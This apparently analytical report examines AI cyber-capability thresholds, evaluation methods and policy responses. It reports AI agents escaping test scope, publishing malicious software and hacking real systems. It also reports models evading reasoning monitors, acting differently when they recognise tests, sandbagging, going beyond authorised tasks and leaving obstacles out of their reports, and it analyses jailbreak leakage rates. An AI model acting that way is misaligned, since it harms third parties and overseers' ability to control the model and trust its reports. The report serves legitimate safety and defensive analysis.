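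The models behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but that may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

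Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying model. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In Anthropic's reruns, clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

Anthropic then rebuilt the scenario as a proper simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do on a real network.

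In AISI's incident, agents that already had permission to use the internet took 19 unsanctioned actions on it in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to Sol, which was running without its cyber classifiers. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the attempts failed and, to the best of AISI's knowledge, caused no real harm.

No barrier failed here, so the incident is evidence of an overly broad permission and of Mythos 5's propensity, but not of an ability to escape. The overall rate of 8% averages several models and probably understates the rate for Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second tester disclosed further cases on the same day and that some attempts had succeeded. If AISI's account is right, those successes came from the second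 tester's cases.

In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security mentions the case in one sentence and gives no cause. If the agent found a new flaw in a well-kept portal, the case would count as a threshold crossing. If a wrong setting exposed the files, or the agent used an account somebody had given it, the fault would lie with the portal or with whoever granted the access. Until the cause is public, the case should not count as evidence for any of these explanations.

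Among the incidents with a known cause, only the Hugging Face escape required unusual skill. The sample is small and includes only escapes that somebody noticed, but it suggests that a tester with limited time should check settings and permissions before buying a stronger sandbox.

### Running such tests safely

Siddik draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face and Anthropic records, which is that the test environment is itself part of the security boundary. He recommends that testers:

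- state the objective and scope of the test;
- list every tool, credential and route out of the network;
- test those routes before the run;
- keep records of the network traffic and of everything the agent does;
- decide in advance who can pause the run, who takes charge of a problem and who notifies the people affected.

None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. In AISI's simulation, clearer wording on that point eliminated about 97% of Astra's attacks. A written rule takes little effort to add, but it can't replace a barrier, since two attacks still occurred.

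Testing the routes out of the environment could take equally little effort. Before the agent starts, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside, and a simple program can keep trying throughout the run in case a setting changes. This would very likely have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations. AI can also help with the search. In July, AISI published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used leading models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform.

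Detection was slower than it should have been. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity ran from 25 to 28 July. Anthropic found its January incident in August. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had time to stop many of them. Someone reviewing the transcripts a week later could only establish the damage.

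A live monitor's success also depends on what it examines. When Anthropic tested its monitors on these incidents, the new ones that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI tested its own monitors by telling Astra to commit sabotage during a coding task and hide it. Monitors that could see the model's actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning, and Astra almost never evaded the most sensitive monitor with access to both. OpenAI's production system was less reliable because Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority rating that alerts the security team. Alarms that wait in a queue do little to stop an agent.

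Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's January incident broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Hard or impossible challenges often put an agent in this position, so a tester should provide a command that ends the run and count its use as a normal result. If the agent asks permission to act outside its scope, the test system should automatically refuse or pause the run until a person answers.

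AISI acknowledged in October that work remained even after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Its Zero Energy tests illustrate the value of having more than one barrier. Mathur reports that the internet was off for every run, so the router error affected the experiment's result but didn't affect anyone outside the experiment.

Switching off the internet makes a test less realistic. Testers can offer a simulated internet instead, as AISI did in its supply-chain test, but a model may detect the inaccuracies and behave differently. When testers don't know how a model tends to behave, it seems right to start with the internet switched off and accept a less realistic result. They can widen access later if the early runs go well.

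Developers have begun to work in roughly this order. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company put Astra under stricter isolation, monitored everything the model did, including its reasoning, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements address a weakness, since the misconfigured environments in Anthropic's incidents all came from one partner.

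Testers should also prepare to respond to an incident. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its analysis of the attackers' commands and code because they could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Siddik therefore counts responders' access to AI models among the controls that need attention. Testers can arrange this access before the first run by getting approval to use a model that will handle such material or by keeping a suitable open-weight model ready on their own machines.

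## Deciding whether the results show a crossing

A developer with a full set of test results still has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a fully patched network once without help, it has that capability, however many times it fails later. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the tools, budget and instructions it was given, and someone else may get more out of it.

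Before a success is counted, someone should check that the target was configured as described, that nobody helped, and that the model really reached the goal, because automatic graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, a hundred failed runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A person can usually tell whether a success is real by repeating the attack on a fresh copy of the target.

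### What makes a score too low or too high

Most errors leave some sign in the records of a run, so testers can look for them before interpreting the score.

| Cause | Effect on the score | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | Too low | The model is still making progress when the budget runs out |
| Weak tools | Too low | The model picks a sensible next step, but its tools can't carry it out |
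| Too little elicitation | Too low | Small changes to the instructions produce successes on different tasks |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | The model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind |
| Broken environment | Too low | Every model stops at the same step, and so does a human expert |
| Answers seen in training | Too high | The score drops on flaws published after the training data ends, or the model uses details that nobody gave it |
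| Missing defenders | Too high | The logs contain actions that would set off alarms on a watched network |
| Set-up error | Too high | The model takes a route that the designers thought they had closed |

Token budgets are easy to set too low. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed limit hides part of the difference between old and new models. Attackers may also use more tokens than testers do. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in one real intrusion in October, AI agents working for the group Vapor Panda read about 1.4 billion tokens. That is 14 times AISI's largest budget for a cyber range and 560 times its limit on short tasks. The comparison is rough because an agent rereads its own record at every step, and people may count those repeated tokens differently. Still, a test that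 stops at 100 million tokens probably doesn't measure the worst case.

Elicitation, or how developers equip a model for these tests, is harder to fix with money. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard way of doing this, which makes their results difficult to compare. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the developer spent an afternoon on the instructions rather than a month.

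One test can overstate a system's ability in some ways and understate it in others. AISI's Zero Energy test probably did both, because it had no defenders but allowed only four days to get the best out of the newer model. There is no reason to expect such errors to cancel out. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing the decision on several evaluations, though it admits that nobody knows which combination is enough. The variety of evaluations matters more than their number, because adding more ranges without defenders mostly repeats the same error.

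### What a few runs can establish

AISI has usually given each model ten or twelve runs on a range. Suppose a model's true success rate is *p*. It succeeds in all of *n* independent runs with probability *pⁿ*. For 12 runs, this probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 78%, so 78% is the 95% lower limit for a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12. The same reasoning gives an upper limit after a series of failures:

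**lower limit after n successes = 0.05^(1/n)**

**upper limit after n failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

The table gives these limits, along with those for some mixed results, which need a slightly longer calculation. Each limit is one-sided.

| Result | True success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs | At least 78% |
| 6 in 10 | At least 30% |
| 3 in 10 | At most 61% |
| 0 in 10 | At most 26% |
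| 0 in 29 | At most 10% |
| 0 in 299 | At most 1% |

Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a network is safe. A model at the 26% limit would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once in ten more attempts.

These limits also apply only to the network tested. Twelve successes are strong evidence about Zero Energy, but it is only one hardened network. If AISI had built 12 networks, chosen at random from some class, and the model had broken into each at the first attempt, the 78% limit would apply to the whole class. That result would be much more useful, but it would take far more work, since AISI needed five months to build and secure a single range.

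An attacker can make up for an unreliable agent by retrying if the attempts are independent. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But independence is a strong assumption. An agent could also average 30% because it always succeeds against three networks in ten and never against the other seven. Retrying against the same network would then add nothing, and the chance of getting into a randomly chosen one would stay at 30%. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to run the agent several times against each of several networks.

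Defenders can also stop attempts from being independent. In October, Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used AI agents to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 151,000 failed attempts and no successes. Lockouts stopped almost 98% of them, so only about 3,000 guesses, or nine per account, had any chance of working. The formula may instead underestimate the chance of success over ten attempts if an agent keeps notes on each failure, because it then starts the next attempt with an advantage.

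### Arguing that a model is unable

A developer that wants to release a model without stronger controls has to argue from failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls this an inability argument. In the example in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer claims that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. Most of the work lies in justifying the thresholds and showing that the tests are valid, both as measurements and as a guide to the world outside the laboratory. For cyber attacks, the argument might have four steps:

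1. To cause the harm, an attacker would need the model to do a particular thing, such as build exploits for fully patched browsers.
2. Any model that could do this would also pass a certain set of easier tests.
3. The model failed those tests.
4. The testers got close to the most the model can do, and attackers will not get much more out of it while it remains in use.

The requirement for easier tests is often overlooked. A model that fails an easy version of an attack would presumably fail the hard version too, but failing the hard version doesn't show that it would fail the easy one. A hard test like Zero Energy is therefore good for showing ability but poor for showing inability. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but might still be able to break into an easier target, such as a dental practice's network.

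The result of the fourth step holds only for a limited time, because somebody may publish a better scaffold a month after release. The developer has to either leave a margin for such improvements from the start or repeat the tests when they appear.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a checklist of "defeaters", or ways such an argument can fail. One is circularity, as when the designers of a test assume that AI systems lack the ability they mean to measure. Another is equivocation, where a developer could test a model using one meaning of "hardened" and draw its conclusion using another. The checklist also includes attackers who have become more capable since the developer described them, and separate safety cases that make incompatible assumptions.

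A developer might instead argue that a model cannot do harm because it lacks some access or tool. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that this argument becomes less convincing as models become more autonomous, since a capable agent could obtain the missing access itself. The agents that reached Hugging Face obtained access they lacked in roughly this way.

### Why "cannot rule out" became the standard

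Proving that an AI system can't do something is very expensive when even a low success rate would be enough to cause harm. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 straight failures. At $20,000 of computing per attempt, that costs about $6 million for one product, or $120 million for 20 products, and a single success would end the test. Proving that a system is capable takes time, because experts have to confirm each exploit and explore enough targets to justify a word like "many". A developer could spend weeks unable to prove either.

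OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra was based on expert opinion and preliminary evaluations from the previous few days. The formal designation came more than three weeks later.

"Cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning, so a cautious developer could apply it to almost any model, while a careless one could rule out the danger on an expert's hunch. Defining the threshold as a success rate, such as 10%, makes the standard testable. If a model fails all of ten runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 26%, so the developer cannot rule out a crossing. If it fails all of 29 runs, the limit falls just under 10%, and the developer can rule out a crossing, provided that elicitation was good and the runs were independent.

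*Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that developers would rely mainly on inability arguments at first, then on other arguments as models improved. Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer has to argue that safeguards and containment will prevent anyone from using the ability to cause unacceptable harm.

### When a model recognises the test

Both kinds of argument assume that the model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may not, and the error could go in either direction. In a test of capability, it might try harder because it infers that a solution exists, or underperform because a high score would lead to restrictions. In a test of propensity, it might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real, as Claude models did in some of Anthropic's reruns.

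Testers can measure the effect by running two versions of the same test, one with obvious signs of a simulation and one without. They need about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 10%. Even then, the model may detect that both versions are simulations.

Reading the model's reasoning for mentions of a test takes fewer resources but is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't notice one.

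Testers need a separate check for deliberate underperformance, because a model that held back evenly across tasks would not show an unusual pattern of failures on easy ones. They can briefly train a copy of the model on a few solved examples and retest it. If the score rises by far more than the model could have learned from so few examples, it probably had the ability already. If the score stays low, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

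### What attackers have done with agents

Real attacks avoid some of these problems, because the defenders are real and nobody has designed the task to be solvable. But investigators see only the attacks that somebody noticed, often at their own customers, and have to infer how much of the work an AI system did.

Anthropic's November 2025 report made the first widely discussed claim of AI-run espionage. According to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a column by an executive at the software company GitLab, the AI did 80–90% of the work and people intervened fewer than seven times, at critical decision points. Those interventions may have mattered a lot, since choosing a target takes little time but requires considerable judgement.

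Tools for such attacks spread quickly in 2026. ARTEX, which appeared in July, is a free penetration-testing framework in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. It contains no model of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers mostly connect it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI describes that family as capable, fairly cheap and without observable guardrails in this use. So the rise in attacks comes largely from models other than those that led developers to declare a crossing.

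CrowdStrike's figures for Vapor Panda show how hard it is to score a real campaign. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed that it did something after getting in at nine of them, or under 5%. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140, or 70%, were compromised, but that count includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence. The second figure is about 15 times the first, so any comparison with a test score would depend heavily on which one is used.

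The evidence on speed is more consistent. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers estimates that a person hacking by hand types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's findings that Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours, and that in another case an agent went from searching public code for secrets to taking data in five minutes. Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026) cites Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, which found that an attacker used AI agents to run a whole ransomware intrusion in under ten hours, compared with about two weeks for a human crew. These are probably among the fastest cases, since slow ones are less likely to be reported.

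The attackers used ordinary methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC found them exploiting default or leaked passwords, weak interfaces between programs, and misconfigurations, rather than new or known flaws. This fits the agency's 2025 forecast of "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

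People also remained involved. In an attack on a Greek government body, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the agent used keys in it to forge an administrator's login. Testing an agent alone could therefore underestimate what an agent and its operator can do together. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, sees no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

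### Which assumptions have failed outside tests

The field evidence covers some of the seven common assumptions about attackers much better than others.

| Assumption | In tests | In real attacks by malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks take time | Failed on undefended ranges | Failed for organisations that need more than a few hours to respond |
| Skill is scarce | Failed for several kinds of task | Probably failing for simple attacks |
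| Attention is scarce | Failed | Failed for forgotten and badly configured systems |
| Attackers are few | Little direct testing | Failed: one ARTEX controller served a campaign against over 200 organisations |
| Isolation holds | Failed in some configurations | No clear case in these campaigns |
| Deceiving staff is costly | Weakened | Little evidence from these campaigns |
| A trusted account acts as its owner intends | Failed in some runs | Failed, through stolen credentials |

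A failed assumption doesn't always mean that AI has outpaced a control. In the last row, for example, Storm-0940 stole credentials belonging to applications made by ConnectWise, an IT services company, and used them to enter its customers' systems. Huntress, a security firm, found successful sign-ins at more than 300 of those customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Agents made the campaign faster, but a person could have used the stolen credentials too, and nobody has explained how the group stole them.

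The case for a crossing is stronger where security depended on attackers' limited attention. A default password on a forgotten server never stopped anyone who tried it, so the server was safe only because nobody had tried. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's warning that agents can now find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. AI has therefore removed the protection that such systems had.

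The evidence on skill is less clear, because many of the named groups are experienced state hackers who didn't need AI to break in. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. CrowdStrike suspects a single person in China was behind attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which exposed the data of about 67,000 people. That suggests one person can now do the work of a team, but the person may have been an experienced hacker.

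PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in the web programming language PHP, provides evidence partway between a test and real-world use. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, people had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. Researchers at the security firm Calif then built working exploits in August 2026, using both AI and their own expertise. The earlier judgment was wrong, though it was defenders who showed this. Attackers made millions of attempts after the disclosure in October. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts four days before the disclosure, when no patch was available. It is unknown whether those attackers used AI, and there were no known breaches at the time.

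So far, AI systems have taken over hardened networks without human guidance only in tests. The lack of real cases is weak evidence that it won't happen, since the models that can do it have mostly been behind their developers' safeguards. Investigators are also most likely to catch noisy attackers. The NCSC observes that current frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and warns that future ones may be quieter. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln told Information Age that even ordinary breaches usually come to light weeks or months later. An attack by a careful agent this autumn might therefore not appear in anyone's figures until next year.

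## Choosing what to change once a threshold is crossed

Developers, defenders and governments can all respond when an AI system crosses a threshold, but they control different things. The timings in the table are rough.

| Who | Possible change | When it starts to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hold training or release | At once | A rival may release the same ability |
| Developer | Limit who can use the ability | At once | Thieves can steal a vetted user's account |
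| Developer | Add safeguards | Weeks | Some attempts still get through |
| Developer | Strengthen containment | Days to weeks | It slows research, and may contain unknown flaws |
| Defender | Take services off the internet | Days | Somebody may need them |
| Defender | Patch faster | Weeks | It doesn't help against zero-days |
| Defender | Detect and respond sooner | Months, if it needs new staff | A fast attack may still finish first |
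| Defender | Rebuild so that a breach does less harm | Months to years | Cost |
| Government | Require testing or reporting | Months to years | It reaches only developers under that government's law |

### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls and let the rest continue. The controls it listed were isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption of the model's parameters, and monitoring of the model's reasoning that can trigger a response to interrupt it.

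OpenAI separately paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. The pause lasted longer for some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI restarted the largest of these on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

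The release followed two days later. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers got access first and other paying customers were to follow, but not users on the free or cheapest plans. The ordinary version refuses most advanced cyber work, which OpenAI reserves for vetted users.

Only 27 days passed between the "cannot rule out" statement and release. OpenAI could probably move that fast because it had been adding cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High. A developer with no safeguards in place would have had to delay release much longer.

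There was also good reason to add controls before release. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. If that is accurate, a threshold that applied only at release would have come too late.

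### Shelving GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it announced that it would not. Rai (2026) explains in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Because these are failures of propensity rather than capability, a capability threshold could not have settled OpenAI's decision.

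One improvement in the model may have been part of the problem. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. An agent that rarely gives up has more occasions to look for a way around its limits.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems again that autumn. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access removes an opportunity for the models to do harm, even if their behaviour doesn't improve.

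GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. The system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) less well, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses in high-risk areas. OpenAI planned to offer the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group.

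Thezvi is unimpressed, partly because in some tests the model is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and OpenAI does not seem to have a plan to fix this. He also expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that things are getting worse. The second argument is plausible but hard to check.

A simpler concern is that OpenAI may have applied its standard inconsistently. It held back GPT-6.1 partly because the model communicated poorly about its work, then released GPT-6.2 with a known weakness in the same area. The weaknesses may differ greatly in severity, but outsiders would need to see a pass mark and both models' scores to know whether GPT-6.2 met the standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

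### What residual rate is tolerable?

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of attempts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of almost five.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests specifically to beat those earlier models, so their low scores are expected. An attacker who designs prompts for Astra may succeed more than 8.5% of the time. But the tests also run the model without the classifiers and account monitoring that surround it in the product. The 8.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of an attacker's real chances, and it could be too high or too low.

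How much leakage is acceptable depends mostly on what happens after a refusal. Let *r* be the chance that an attempt gets an answer, and *b* the chance that a refused attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. An attacker who needs *k* answers, and keeps trying for each one, gets them all with probability

**[r / (r + (1 − r)b)]ᵏ**

The table assumes an operation that needs 50 answers. The values of *b* are invented.

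| Chance that a refused attempt ends in a ban | Leakage of 41% (Sol) | Leakage of 8.5% (Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3% | Under one in a billion |

Without bans, better refusals only slow the attacker down. To get 50 answers, an attacker needs about 120 attempts at Sol's refusal rate and 590 at Astra's, and a program can easily send either number automatically. With even a 1% chance of a ban, Astra's better refusals cut the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 80.

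A developer can also work backwards from the harm it will accept. Suppose 1,000 serious attackers try each year and the developer will accept one success a decade. Each attacker's chance of success must then stay below one in 10,000. If *b* is 1%, leakage has to drop to about 4.7%. The developer could instead leave leakage at 8.5% and raise *b* to 1.9%. But one success a decade seems far too many for a level that OpenAI defines by thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, a leakage of 8.5% is tolerable only if other layers stop nearly everything that leaks through.

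These calculations are too optimistic if banned attackers can open new accounts and continue where they left off. The calculations also fail if someone finds a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without redesign. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. This suggests that the cost of finding a jailbreak that produces a working exploit is a more useful limit than a refusal rate.

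When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on the model with its safeguards, none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. OpenAI also ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Its testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, so outsiders would find the task harder. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The layered system did better than expected from the 91.5% figure, though a well-funded criminal group could also afford a long search.

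Vetted access creates another kind of leakage. The ordinary version of Astra completes 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, completes 92%. Someone who steals an approved defender's account gets most of that ability, and OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model. OpenAI still blocks much of the most advanced work for approved defenders, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of such work. But protection against misuse of Astra now depends partly on the security of a few hundred customers' logins, so a developer should make the rules for those logins as strict as the ones for its own staff.

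OpenAI guards against unauthorised action partly with monitors that run alongside the agent and do not check each step before it happens. OpenAI acknowledges that these monitors may miss bad behaviour or catch it only after it has caused some harm. For some requests sent by other companies' software, the monitors can raise an alert but can't pause the agent.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

OpenAI's holds in 2026 were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them. Anthropic once had a stricter written policy, in which it pledged to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one under which it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead.

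Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up no safer. This argument is somewhat persuasive for cyber misuse, because if a rival will release an equally capable model in two months, a six-month pause keeps the capability from attackers for only two months.

The main objection is that the exception applies when the race is closest, which is also when a company is under most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic would also judge its own lead, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The exception also makes its promise a much weaker example for other companies to copy.

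The argument about competitors also doesn't apply well to containment. If a developer's agents can escape its test environment, they endanger other people's systems no matter how fast its rivals are moving. A more defensible policy would make a pause in release depend on what competitors are doing, but require the developer to pause unconditionally any training or testing it cannot contain.

Anthropic still showed restraint after dropping the pledge. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because the model could find and exploit zero-days on its own. But a hospital cannot base its plans on restraint that a company might not show next time.

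### What governments have added

The US government has so far used one very light measure and one very heavy one. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Astra went through a voluntary White House review and that officials requested no changes to its safety measures. This is the developer's account, and it is weak evidence of safety unless we know what the reviewers tested.

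The heavy measure was an export-control directive that, as of July 2026, required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employs, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer, so defenders lost access too.

A reporting rule would be more proportionate. It could require developers to publish the budgets and configurations behind a threshold decision, and to report an escape within a fixed number of days. But a deadline that starts when the developer discovers the escape would not have helped during the week when OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face attack, so the rule would also have to require live monitoring.

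The News' *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that the British government will spend £60 million on the first stage of a National Cyber Shield and £70 million on a centre that deals with exposed systems and vulnerabilities.

### Do established controls suffice?

Many security professionals think the alarm about AI agents has gone too far. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) gathers several of their arguments about rather different dangers.

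Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, says this is not credible because Amodei does not explain how the attack would work, how the agents would persist or how they would escape the police. His criticism is fair, because none of the tests so far comes close to showing such an ability, and defenders cannot work out what to change from a warning that does not explain how the attack would work.

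Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines that are effectively supercomputers. His argument is persuasive for home and office computers, but data centres rent out powerful machines, and an agent with a stolen account might rent some, so "zero" is too strong. An agent can also do damage without copying itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on a model that stayed where it was.

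Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cyber security agency CISA, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented most of the 2026 incidents with a known cause, which largely supports his claim. But leading AI companies did not always have well-known controls in place, so it is hard to assume that a local council will.

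The NCSC agrees that the tools exist. Peter Haigh argues, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that organisations now have to apply them much more urgently and check that they work. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long rather than new ways to attack. He said this in early November, before AISI published its Zero Energy results, which complicate his point because the models found routes through a network that competent reviewers had approved.

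Zero Energy is also the closest thing to a test of whether established controls are enough, which makes the network worth comparing with the NCSC's own advice.

| NCSC advice | What Zero Energy had |
|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary exposure | A router error that left internal servers reachable |
| Know what is connected and who owns it | A network that AISI built itself, though it missed the router error |
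| Fix flaws within hours | Patches at least ten weeks old when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked |
| Monitor constantly and respond fast | Automatic protection, with nobody responding |
| Be able to isolate and recover systems | Nobody to isolate anything during the attack |
| Take unmanageable legacy systems offline | No legacy systems |
| Protect administrators' accounts | A dedicated workstation, but with Credential Guard off |

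The models succeeded against a network that fully followed only the advice on legacy systems. This shows that a reasonable selection from the list is not enough, at least when nobody responds, though following the whole list might still be enough.

Most organisations run only some of the established controls, and often not the best ones. Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell told ITPro that he is frustrated to still be discussing default passwords and poorly secured remote access. The experts who trust established controls are probably right about what those controls could do. The NCSC is worried about the controls that organisations actually have, and the evidence for that worry is much stronger.

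### What a defender should change first

According to Engadget, the NCSC advises treating risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This is easier to do if the reviewer starts with the risks that the organisation accepted. The entries to reopen are those marked "unlikely" because an attack would need an expert, several weeks or unusual interest in a small target. A risk marked unlikely because the machine has no network connection can wait, once someone has checked that the machine is still disconnected.

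Reducing exposure should usually come first, because it helps regardless of the attacker's skill. Suppose a company has 40 services on the internet, and each has a 2% chance of letting an attacker in during a given month. If those chances are independent, the company has a 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, chance of at least one break-in that month. Patching twice as fast might halve the chance for each service to 1%, which would lower the total to 33%. Taking 30 of the 40 services offline would lower it to 18%, and also works against zero-days.

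Most companies can't take everything offline, so they also need to limit what a successful intruder can do. The News mentions recent attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets. If a supermarket's fridges hold their temperature when staff disconnect them from the network, such an attack would be inconvenient but wouldn't spoil the food. Rebuilding systems this way is slow and expensive, but it is one of the few changes that will still help if the next model is much better at breaking in.

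### Does early access for defenders close the gap?

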